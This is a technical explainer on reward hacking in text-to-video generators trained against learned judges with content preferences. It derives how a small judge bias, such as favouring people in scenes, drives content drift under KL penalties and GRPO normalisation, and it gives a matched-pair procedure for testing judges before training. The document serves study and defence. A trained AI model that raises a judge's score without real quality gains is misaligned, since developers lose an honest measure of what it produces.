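# Reward hacking when a video generator is trained against a vision-language judge with content preferences

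## How a video generator is trained against a learned judge

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short video. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned videos, and many then train it further to make videos that people like better. Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every video generated during this further training, so a second network, called the judge, scores them instead. The judge takes a prompt and a video and returns a single number, the reward, and training adjusts the generator to increase that number.

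The prompt "a street market at dawn" doesn't specify whether anyone is in the picture. Before training against the judge, the generator will make some videos with sellers setting up their stalls and some with only the stalls, and both kinds fit the prompt. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to videos with people in them, whatever the prompt, the generator can raise its reward by putting people in more of its videos. The training procedure doesn't distinguish this from making better videos. Something similar has happened with still images. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*) noticed late in a training run that their judge scored images with human subjects higher and that the generator occasionally added people the prompt had not mentioned.

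### From noise to video

Most current generators, including Wan and HunyuanVideo, work on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, rather than directly on pixels. An encoder turns a video into this smaller block of numbers, and a decoder turns latents back into video. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026), for example, uses Wan latents with 16 channels, 21 positions in time and a spatial grid of 60 by 104, or about two million numbers. The decoded clip has nearly a hundred million colour values.

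The generator learns to make latents by learning to remove noise. In flow matching, the method behind many recent models, training takes the latent of a real video $x_0$ and a block of random noise $x_1$ and mixes them in some proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from video to noise. To make a new video, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, computes that direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats a few dozen times until it reaches $t=0$. The decoder then converts the result into video frames. Older diffusion models mix in the noise on a different schedule and usually predict the noise itself, but they use the same loop of gradual denoising.

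Different starting noise gives a different video for the same prompt, so the street market sometimes has people in it. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), the early denoising steps determine the global structure and the late ones refine detail. The early steps therefore presumably determine whether there is a crowd, and the late ones refine the texture of people's coats.

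Developers train a video generator further because the first round of training rewards likeness to the data. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers do after that round, describes the result as something like the average web video, with motion blur, careless composition and a lot of static scenes. The survey adds that small movements are safer for a generator because they leave fewer chances for visible errors.

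### The judges

Most judges learn from comparisons. Raters see two outputs for one prompt and pick the better one, and the judge learns to give the chosen output $y^+$ a higher reward than the rejected one $y^-$. The usual loss, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss records which output won and leaves out why. If the winning outputs contained people more often than the losing ones, the judge can reduce its loss by giving people a higher score, and it will do so whether or not any rater had people in mind. Raters bring habits of their own, too. Li and colleagues report from the work on DenseDPO, a training method, that raters who compared clips made from unrelated noise tended to favour slow-motion clips without artefacts.

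The simplest judges score still images. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are pretrained networks for matching images to text (CLIP or its relative BLIP), fine-tuned on human choices. To use one on video, a developer scores some of the frames and averages the scores, so the judge has no access to motion.

A vision-language model (VLM) reads images or video together with text, and a VLM judge is built on such a model. The standard example for video is VideoReward, which most training papers call VideoAlign. It separately scores visual quality, motion quality and fit to the text. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (Zheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines the three scores into a single reward by taking a weighted sum. A generator can therefore earn a higher reward even when its motion gets worse, if its visual quality improves enough.

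A general-purpose VLM can also serve as the judge without being trained for it. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) turn each prompt into five yes/no checks, such as whether a requested object appears or whether the camera pans the right way. They give the video and the checks to Qwen3.5-9B, and the reward is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answers. Because the checks come from the prompt alone, those for the street market would cover stalls and early light but probably not people. That leaves less room for irrelevant content to affect the reward, but it still can, because the VLM may well assign a higher probability to "yes, this is a market" when shoppers are in view.

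The remaining family of judges reads latents, often through layers taken from a generator, and never decodes the video. One reason to build such judges is that pixel judges are of little use in the middle of denoising. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) found that VideoAlign's scores for decoded, half-finished videos diverged substantially at high noise from its scores for clean videos. The other reason is memory. Liu, Yang and colleagues measured 51.4% less peak memory for a training update with their latent judge than with HPSv3, a strong VLM judge for images. Latent judges learn from the same sort of human comparisons as other judges and can pick up the same biases. The judge that scored people higher in the opening example was a latent judge.

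Liu, Yang and colleagues tested image judges on four collections of human choices, where guessing would get 50%. The CLIP-based judges averaged between 65% and 71% agreement, HPSv3 reached 75%, and their own latent judge reached 71%, or 72% when it combined readings at several noise levels. The best judge in that comparison therefore disagrees with the human choice about one time in four. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human choices, but a generator can exploit any part that is systematic.

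VideoAlign is the most common judge in the 2026 video work. Zheng and colleagues train HunyuanVideo-1.5 against it, and Wang, Qian and colleagues train the same generator against VideoAlign, VideoScore2, UnifiedReward2 and Qwen3.5-9B in turn. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) use a latent judge with the smallest Wan2.1 model. The CLIP-based image judges are now mainly held out, which means they play no part in training and are used only to check its results. Both Zheng and colleagues and Liu, Yang and colleagues use PickScore that way. Image generators are trained with a wider range of rewards, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists object detectors among the sources.

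### Four ways to use the score

Group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, came to video from language models. One round goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and make a group of $G$ videos from different noise. Wang, Qian and colleagues make four, each 81 frames long, in 20 denoising steps.
2. Decode the videos and let the judge score them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, its standing within the group:

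$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

4. Change the generator's weights so that the denoising steps behind videos with a positive advantage become more probable, and the steps behind videos with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the four street markets score 0.70 and 0.66 with people and 0.60 and 0.56 without. The mean is 0.63 and the standard deviation about 0.054, so the advantages are 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. The update reinforces both videos with people and suppresses both without. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale: had the four scores lain ten times closer together, the advantages would have been exactly the same. (The survey by Li and colleagues gives a version of GRPO without the division. In that version a small difference in score stays small.)

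Step 4 hides a difficulty. Ordinary flow-matching sampling is deterministic, so once the starting noise is fixed there is no probability to raise or lower. Video GRPO therefore adds a little fresh noise at every denoising step. Each step becomes a random draw around a mean that the network predicts, with log-probability

$$-\frac{\lVert \text{next latent} - \text{predicted mean}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const.}$$

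where $\sigma_t$ is the size of the added noise. Making a step more probable means moving the predicted mean towards the place where the latent actually went. A clipping rule keeps each update modest. If $\rho$ is the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the video was made, the training maximises $\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)$. For a video with a positive advantage, there is nothing more to gain once the step is $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as before.

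Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier recipes add too much noise, which produces jittery videos and makes the judge's scores less reliable.

Each video gets only one reward, and the standard method applies the resulting advantage equally to every denoising step and every region of the picture. If the highest-scoring market video in a group had both better light and two shoppers, the update makes both more likely. Over many groups, coincidental features should average out, leaving those that consistently accompany a high score. These may include better light, and also shoppers if the judge scores videos with them higher.

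Reward-gradient training replaces the comparison with backpropagation. Because the generator and judge are both neural networks, backpropagation can compute how to change each number in the latent to raise the reward, and from there how to change the generator's weights. In ReFL, a common recipe, the sampler stores the information needed for gradients only at the end of the denoising run. The generator's estimate of the clean latent then goes to the judge, and the loss is minus the reward. This requires a judge with a usable gradient, which a VLM that writes its verdict as text usually lacks. If the judge takes pixels, the gradient must also pass back through the decoder.

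The gradient points towards the changes that raise the judge's score fastest, which can include changes no viewer would count as an improvement. Su and colleagues used gradients from a fixed latent judge to train a generator. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing latents unlike those the judge had learned from, and the reward kept rising while motion and image quality fell.

Direct preference optimisation, DPO, can use the judge purely as a sorter. In VideoDPO, as Li and colleagues describe it, the starting point is several videos for each prompt. A composite score for visual quality and text fit ranks them, the ranking supplies pairs of a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, and pairs with a wide gap in score count for more. The generator $\pi_\theta$ then trains on the pairs, with the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the point of comparison:

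$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This objective trains the generator to make the winner more probable, compared with the starting model, by a larger factor than the loser. The probability of a finished video is intractable for a diffusion generator, so in practice training uses the denoising error on each video instead. If most of the winning market videos have people in them, the generator learns to add people, just as under GRPO. But when all the pairs date from before training, the judge never scores anything the changed generator makes, so the generator can't stumble on a new weakness in the judge and be rewarded for exploiting it.

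Best-of-N doesn't change the generator's weights. The generator makes N videos for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the top one. *LatSearch* (2026) describes a related method in which a latent judge scores partly denoised videos to steer the search. Plain best-of-N can only return videos that the starting model could already make, but it changes which ones users see. If the judge scores videos with people higher, users will see more people.

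### The KL penalty

Nothing in the reward itself holds the rest of the generator's behaviour in place. The usual remedy is to charge for change. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

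The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's distribution of videos has moved from the starting model's. Each video the trained generator makes has a probability under that generator and another under the starting model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. In video GRPO, each denoising step is a draw around a predicted mean, so the divergence at each step is the squared distance between the two networks' predicted means for the same latent, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

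The penalty depends on how far the generator moves, regardless of direction. It applies both to changes that make the video sharper and to changes that put more people in it, and the formula has no term for which change the developer wanted.

Some recipes replace the starting model in this formula with a later copy of the generator. Zheng and colleagues think a fixed reference is too restrictive for long runs, because the best generator may be far from the starting model. Comparing with the previous update instead limits the speed of change, but they note that many small steps can still add up to a large one. They therefore combine that limit with a reference that they periodically reset to the current generator. This may well improve the reward, but the penalty no longer measures distance from the starting model, so a low penalty late in the run doesn't rule out a slow change in content.

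### Content preference, drift and reward hacking

A content preference is a property of the judge. It is a systematic difference in score between videos that differ in what they show, when prompt fit and technical quality are equal. The natural test is a matched pair, two videos that differ in one attribute and are otherwise as alike as possible. For an attribute $a$, such as visible people, the size of the preference is the average of

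$$r(\text{video with } a,\ x) - r(\text{video without } a,\ x)$$

over many matched pairs and many prompts $x$ that don't mention $a$. A single pair proves little, since something else always differs slightly.

Drift is a change during training in the share of the generator's videos that have some content or style the prompts did not ask for. For example, if prompts for street markets don't mention people, but people appear in 50% of the starting model's videos and 80% of the trained generator's, the drift is 30 percentage points. Drift is measured from the starting model's share, which may not have been sensible.

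Reward hacking here means a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the quality the judge was meant to measure. This follows Li and colleagues, who require only that the score improve without a proportional gain in actual quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the flawed score has to make the true objective strictly worse. The looser definition suits video better because adding two shoppers to a street market can raise the score without making the video worse, which would not count as reward hacking under the strict definition. Detecting reward hacking requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or a held-out judge.

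None of the three (a judge's content preference, content drift and reward hacking) implies the others. A judge can have a content preference that causes no drift because the training was short or the penalty was strong. The choice of training prompts can cause drift without any contribution from the judge. A generator can also hack the reward with fine-grained artefacts without changing what its videos show.

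If a judge scores a sharp clip of the market above a blurred copy, the ranking is correct because the clips differ in technical quality. The ranking is no longer correct if the "sharper" clip has halos around every edge, or if the prompt asked for mist.

If the prompt is "a crowd at a street market at dawn", a judge that scores a clip with people above an empty one is measuring prompt fit, as intended. It could still have a content preference. For example, if two clips show equally large crowds and the one with better-looking faces always scores higher, the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

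With the original prompt, which doesn't mention people, the same difference in score is a content preference, provided raters find the two clips equally well made and equally faithful to the prompt. A market arguably implies people, making an empty one a poorer answer, which is a reason to test on prompts like "a mountain lake" as well. If the prompt were "an empty street market", a judge that still scored the clip with people higher would be wrong about prompt fit.

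A harder objection is that viewers may prefer markets with people, in which case the scores of a judge trained on their choices correctly reflect their taste. This is still a content preference under the definition, because neither technical quality nor prompt fit explains it. Whether training on it is reward hacking depends on what the developer meant the judge to measure. Adding shoppers is a success if the aim was to give viewers whatever they would pick, but it is reward hacking if the aim was better-made videos of what the prompt describes, because the score rises without the videos being better made.

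## How a judge's preference changes what the generator makes

How far content drifts depends mainly on the share of videos that had the attribute the judge prefers before training, the size of that preference, and the weight β on the KL penalty. If training reaches the optimum of its objective, a short formula gives the final share. Real training falls short of that optimum, but the formula shows how a small difference in score can change most of what the generator makes.

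### The best generator under a KL penalty

Take one prompt, and suppose the generator $\pi$ already strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty. Moving a little probability from one video to another then can't improve the objective. So the reward, minus the cost of extra probability, must be the same for every video $y$:

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \text{constant}$$

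Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the full proof. The formula is much older than video generators: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution and β has the role of temperature.

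The best generator therefore makes the same videos as the starting model in different proportions. To see what happens to content, let the judge's score be $q + b$ for videos with some attribute and $q$ for videos without it, where $q$ is the quality the judge is meant to measure and $b$ is the content preference. If quality has the same distribution in both kinds of video, it cancels when we compare them, and what remains is

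$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

Suppose 10% of the starting model's street-market videos have people in them (odds of 1 to 9), and $b = 0.2$. At β = 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 and the share rises to 23%. At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and the share is 45%. At β = 0.05, the factor is 55 and the share is 86%. Halving β squares the factor, so a modest change in the penalty can turn a small increase in the share into a very large one.

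For the same preference and other starting shares, the results are:

| Share before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Only the ratio of $b$ to β matters. A developer who multiplies all the judge's scores by ten and leaves β alone has made the exponent ten times larger, so a preference of 0.2 means nothing until we know the scale. (Matched pairs give an estimate of $b$ before training starts.)

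The formula also gives the effect of the moving reference that Zheng and colleagues use. If the generator reached its optimum before each reset, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$ in every period. At β = 0.1, the share of markets with people would rise from 10% to 45% in the first period and to 86% in the second, although the penalty would measure only the movement since the last reset.

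*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) comes close to testing whether real training just reweights what the starting model could already make. It compares the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained by GRPO with a small KL penalty. The reward was for correctness, meaning the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Of 398 prompts, with 128 tries at each, the trained model solved 20 that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved 3 that the trained model didn't. Given 1,024 tries at those 20 prompts, the starting model solved half of them. Training had mostly made rare successes common, as the formula predicts. The trained model's lead was largest on prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. A person looking through 8 of the starting model's images found a correct one for only 52% of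 these prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. People in a street market are presumably an easier case than spatial relations, because the starting model already makes them.

### How much of the gain is content

A rise in reward can come from both better quality and more favoured content, and the same formula separates the two. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ across the starting model's videos for a prompt. Multiplying this distribution by $e^{q/\beta}$ raises average quality by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Content adds $b$ times the change in the attribute's share to the average reward.

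With $b = 0.2$ and β = 0.1, the share of videos with the preferred content rises from 10% to 45%, which adds 0.07 to the average reward. If $s = 0.2$, quality adds 0.40, and content supplies about 15% of the judged gain. If $s = 0.05$, quality adds only 0.025, and content supplies about 74%. The judge and its preference are the same in both cases, and only $s$, the variation in quality among the starting model's videos, differs. When those videos are already uniformly decent, there is little reward to gain from quality, so content supplies more of the total.

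When the penalty is strong, both gains are proportional to variance, $s^2$ for quality and $b^2p(1-p)$ for content, where $p$ is the starting share. Content's fraction of the early gain therefore equals its fraction of the variance in the judge's scores on the starting model's videos, which is 8% in the first example and 59% in the second. A developer can estimate this fraction before training.

However far β falls, content can add at most $b(1-p)$, here 0.18, because the share cannot exceed 100%. The formula sets no limit on the gain from quality, although real quality certainly has one.

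### Ties in GRPO

GRPO as most developers run it doesn't optimise quite this objective, because it divides by the spread of scores within the group. Consider four videos of exactly equal quality, one of which has people in it. The scores are $q+b$, $q$, $q$ and $q$. The mean is $q + b/4$, so the favoured video lies $0.75b$ above it, and the standard deviation is $0.433b$. The advantages are

$$\frac{0.75\,b}{0.433\,b} \approx 1.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-0.25\,b}{0.433\,b} \approx -0.58 \text{ for each of the others}$$

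The preference $b$ cancels out, so a preference of 0.2 and one of 0.0002 produce the same update. That update is as large as the one for a video that really was far better than the other three. Some implementations, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this protects only against differences about as small as the constant.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, solved for the point at which training settles in the language-model version of GRPO when there are only two possible answers and one always scores higher. In large groups, the higher-scoring answer's final share depends on its starting share and on β, but not on the gap between the scores. With a starting share of 10% and β = 0.1, their formula gives a final share of about 99% for large groups and about 91% for groups of two. Without GRPO's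 division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a gap of 0.02 at the same β would have moved the share from 10% to 12%.

Videos usually differ in quality too, so the spread of scores doesn't depend on $b$ alone. Vojnovic and Yun show that for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ amounts to replacing β with $\beta\sigma$. A nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.02 when a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and like 0.005 when it is 0.05. The preference's effect therefore depends on its size relative to the group's spread. As the generator's videos for a prompt become more alike, the spread shrinks and the penalty weakens.

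Experiments on language models give some support to this kind of analysis. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated the resting point for a task with a diversity bonus and then trained a 9-billion-parameter model. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted resting point by up to 0.19, and the trained models came within 0.01 of the prediction. In that task the division moved the result away from the extreme, so its effect depends on both the reward and the group size.

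*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to these inflated numbers, which it calls an "illusory advantage". It reports that judges such as HPSv2 give nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt, and that dividing by a tiny spread makes the update large. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to both noise and consistent preferences. Noise favours one kind of image in one group and another kind in the next, so it largely cancels over many groups, while a consistent preference does not. The paper's remedy is to have a judge compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as the reward. This may well help with noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference. In the tie above, if the judge consistently picks the video with people and the other three beat one another once each, the win rates are 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, and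 the favoured video's advantage is again 1.73.

### Pressure falls on what the prompt leaves open

A judge's preference between prompts produces no drift. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 to the score of every video of a person but not to videos of landscapes. For the prompt "a chef chopping onions", all four videos in the group show a chef, so all four scores and their mean rise by 0.3, and the advantages don't change. In the exponential formula, $Z$ also cancels the extra 0.3.

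This cancellation is useful because scores differ a lot from prompt to prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that both the range and the upper limit of the reward depended on the prompt.

Only the preference among videos for the same prompt remains, and it has no effect unless those videos differ. It changes little for "a crowded street market", since nearly every video already has people. "A street market at dawn" doesn't specify whether people are present, so the preference has its full effect. For "an empty street market", a judge that also scores prompt fit should deduct points for people, and the exponent then contains $b$ minus that deduction. If the deduction is smaller than $b$, people become more common even for this prompt.

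The starting share also affects how fast the generator drifts. If 10% of its videos have the attribute at the start, only about 34% of four-video groups contain videos both with and without it, and in the other groups the attribute has no influence on the update. With a 1% share, only about 4% of groups contain both. Drift towards a rare attribute should therefore begin slowly and speed up as the generator produces it more often, so it may be hard to notice in the first few hundred updates.

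### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has the same effect without training. If eight videos tie on quality and a preference for people breaks the tie, the winner has people in it whenever at least one of the eight does. If 10% of the generator's videos have people in them, that happens with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. As in GRPO, the size of $b$ doesn't matter in a tie. Under a KL penalty with $b = 0.2$, it would take a β of about 0.08 to raise the share from 10% to 57%.

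Differences in quality weaken the effect. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to $b$, the winner of eight has people in it about 27% of the time. Best-of-N also limits the effect, because it can make a video at most N times as likely. Content with a 1% share stays below 8% in best-of-8, however strong the preference.

### Stable preferences and unfamiliar videos

So far the judge has added the same $b$ to the same kind of video before and after training. A judge can also fail because the generator starts making videos unlike any in the judge's training data, where its scores may become meaningless. This seems to have happened in the run by Su and colleagues in which reward rose while motion and image quality fell. The survey by Liu, He and Li also discusses the two problems separately. It attributes loss of variety to judges' built-in preferences for certain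 styles, compositions and colours. Its section on reward hacking describes GARDO, a method based on the idea that generators exploit the regions where a judge is most uncertain.

If a judge has a stable preference for certain content, its scores on matched pairs of videos from the starting model show it before training begins. During training, the favoured content gradually becomes more common, while each video still looks like something the starting model might have made. Human ratings of technical quality don't necessarily fall, and may rise. Training can also reduce an attribute that the judge scores lower. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), for example, reports a 61% average loss of motion in a video editor trained against a composite reward.

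Checking with other judges may not reveal a stable preference, since judges that learned from similar data can share it. Bhatnagar's comparison of best-of-16 with GRPO shows a similar shared error, though in judging correctness. A VLM picked the best-of-16 images, and a VLM from a different family judged the results. The VLM judge accepted more of the picker's mistakes and found no gap between the two methods, while people found the picked images 5.5 points worse in one check and 6.5 in another.

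Matched pairs from the starting model can't show when the generator has begun to make unfamiliar kinds of videos, because the starting model doesn't make such videos. The signs are visible damage in the videos, falling human ratings, and disagreement among judges that agreed early in training.

If the problem is that the videos are unfamiliar to the judge, a developer can keep the generator closer to the starting model, stop training earlier, or collect human choices on the new videos and retrain the judge. Retraining won't remove a stable preference if the raters share it. Penalising videos on which the judge is uncertain won't help either, because the judge may score videos of people higher with little uncertainty. The developer has to correct the preference itself or balance the content some other way.

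A stronger KL penalty reduces drift from a stable preference, but it also reduces the quality gain. To hold the share of markets with people to 15% instead of 45%, β would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.43. With $s = 0.2$, that cuts the quality gain from 0.40 to 0.09.

One failure can also lead to the other. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2 and got oversaturated pictures. At first, HPSv2's mild preference for strong colour is probably stable. After enough training, the colours may be stronger than anything in the judge's data, which would make its scores unreliable as well as biased.

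### The over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of this decline come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy judges on its choices, and optimised language models against the proxies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell.

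Reweighting would produce the rising half even with a perfect judge. Shifting a normal distribution of quality up by $s^2/\beta$ gives a KL divergence of $K = s^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $s\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more at the same KL in their model, where answers have independent, normally distributed rewards. A stable preference doesn't explain the falling half. If the reward is $q + b$ and quality is independent of content, true quality keeps rising as β falls, though it rises less for the same total KL. The fall must come from a judge whose errors grow with distance from the original generator, or from some content being actually worse.

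Aouad and colleagues also examined the effect of the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles $\log M$, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

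The curves in these experiments measure how well a proxy reproduces the gold model's preferences, so they can't reveal a content preference that came from the gold model. The proxies learn from the gold model's choices, and the gold model then grades the result. If the gold model prefers some irrelevant feature, a proxy that copies this preference is scored as correct.

Image generators partly show the same pattern. Ba and colleagues trained one against CLIP alone, the weakest of their four judges at predicting human choices. By step 200, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and the other scores had hardly moved. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3%, while the human-preference scores HPS and HP were down 2.8% and 4.4%. The score from the fourth judge, ICT, was up 6.2%. ICT and HP predict human choices about equally well (88% of the time), so even good held-out judges gave conflicting evidence about whether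 the images had improved. The results fit the shape of the 2022 curve but don't confirm its formula, because the experiment tracks training steps instead of KL divergence and uses other models in place of people.

In the HPSv2 run by Wang, Li and colleagues, three held-out measures of image quality (PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score) all rose slightly after training. But the score on a separate test of whether images matched their prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8, with the largest drop in style. The quality measures alone would not have revealed this decline.

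In *WTF?!* (2026), quadrupling the reward's weight raised the HPSv2 score by 0.023 and lowered two measures of diversity by 0.022 and 0.013. The paper's method penalises distance from the starting model in a different way from KL, but raising the reward's weight works much like lowering β.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Some developers remove the KL penalty by setting β to zero, and the formula then has no finite answer. In an idealised GRPO without penalty or normalisation, each small update multiplies the odds of the favoured content by the same factor, so training time takes the place of 1/β and only stopping early limits the drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for language models trained with an unreliable checker. The share of wrong answers goes to 0 or 1 without a penalty, but settles in between with any positive β, though possibly very close to 1. *Expected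 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself, because maximising average reward favours concentrating on the best-scoring outcome and the KL penalty only counteracts this.

A short run stops well before the optimum, so the drift is smaller than the formula predicts. The drift can also be worse than predicted, because a network can't represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the ideal distribution is out of reach, training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. This argument is qualitative and concerns models that write one token at a time, so it may not apply to video. A more ordinary complication is that one set of weights serves all prompts, so what the generator learns from prompts about street markets can change its videos of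 mountain lakes, even if the judge has no preference about people at lakes.

If videos with the attribute are also better by $\delta$ on average, with the same spread in quality, the exponent becomes $(b+\delta)/\beta$. If people are hard to render and make videos worse by 0.2, a preference of 0.2 for people offsets this, and the share of videos with people stays the same. If still videos have fewer visible errors and are better by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 their share rises from 30% to 54% even when the judge has no content preference.

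The share of videos with people can rise during training even if their average quality is the same as that of empty scenes. Videos with people might vary more in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.25 against 0.20 for empty scenes. The exponential weighting favours the very best videos, and more of those would then have people in them. At β = 0.1 and $b = 0$, the share of videos with people would rise from 10% to about 25%. Such a rise therefore doesn't prove that the judge prefers people. Matched pairs can separate the two explanations because they hold quality fixed while the content changes.

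## Testing a judge for content preferences before training

A developer can measure a judge's content preferences without training anything, by scoring matched pairs of videos and asking people about the same pairs. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the attributes that the training prompts leave open. Make several videos for each of a few dozen prompts with the starting model, and note what varies between videos for the same prompt: whether people appear, how close the camera is, how much moves, how bright the picture is. Count how often each attribute appears, because the drift formula needs its starting share.
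2. Build matched pairs for each attribute, over many prompts that don't mention it.
3. Score both videos in a pair against the same neutral prompt. The average difference in score estimates the preference $b$.
4. Show people the same pairs, without the scores, and ask which video is better made and which fits the prompt better.
5. Report how far the judge's preference exceeds the raters'.
6. Divide the average difference in score by the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the judge's scores on the starting model's videos for a single prompt.

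The full difference in score predicts drift, because training rewards all of it, whether or not people share the preference. The developer can tell whether the drift would be a mistake from how far the judge's difference exceeds the raters'. It is also worth asking raters which video they would rather watch, and keeping those answers separate from the ones about quality.

Dividing by the spread makes the result usable for GRPO, which divides by much the same quantity. For large groups, a preference of $k$ spreads multiplies the odds of the attribute by $e^{k/\beta}$ at the optimum. The spread has to come from videos for the same prompt, because pooling scores over all prompts would add differences between prompts to the spread and make the preference look too small.

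### Where the pairs come from

One way to make test pairs is to take a video of an empty market from the starting model and add shoppers with a video editor. The stalls, light and camera path stay nearly the same, so relatively few pairs are needed to detect a small preference. But only one video in each pair has been edited, and the judge may be reacting to traces of the editing, such as sharpening or colour changes across the whole picture or a faint seam around each shopper. To reduce this problem, the developer can add people to some empty markets and remove them from some busy ones. If the traces change the score equally in both directions, they cancel when the score difference between the busy and empty versions is averaged over the two directions.

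Researchers who work on text judges also use a double rewrite to deal with imperfect edits, which *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions in its survey of earlier work. For video, this would mean removing the shoppers, putting them back, and comparing the restored video with the one without them. Both videos would then have been through the editor, although the restored one would have been through it twice.

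The starting model can also make the pairs itself, from the same noise and two prompts, one with "full of shoppers" added and one with "nobody about". The judge scores both videos against the plain prompt. The videos have no editing traces and look like the ones the judge will score in training. But the added words change more than the attribute being tested. With shoppers in the scene, the camera may sit further back, more things move, and the generator has to draw faces, which it may do badly. Using more pairs averages out accidental differences but not these systematic ones. Measuring the properties likely to change with the attribute, such as the amount of motion, and keeping only pairs with similar values removes part of the problem.

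Labeled real footage has no generation errors, but clips of markets with people are filmed during opening hours, while clips of empty markets come from other times of day and perhaps other photographers. The judge may also treat real and generated video differently, so a gap on real clips doesn't necessarily carry over to training. Pairing a real clip with a generated one is worse, because the label then coincides with the difference between real and generated.

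Edited and generated pairs have different confounders, so if both give about the same gap, the attribute itself is the likely cause. Real footage is better as a third check than as the main measurement. The same designs work for faces, where an editor changes age or attractiveness, and for motion, where a series of clips with increasing movement replaces the pair.

### Controls

The easiest control is to score a pair of videos with no intended difference. Scoring one video twice shows how much the judge's score varies by itself. Comparing its score with that of a copy the editor was told to leave unchanged shows how much editing alone raises or lowers the score.

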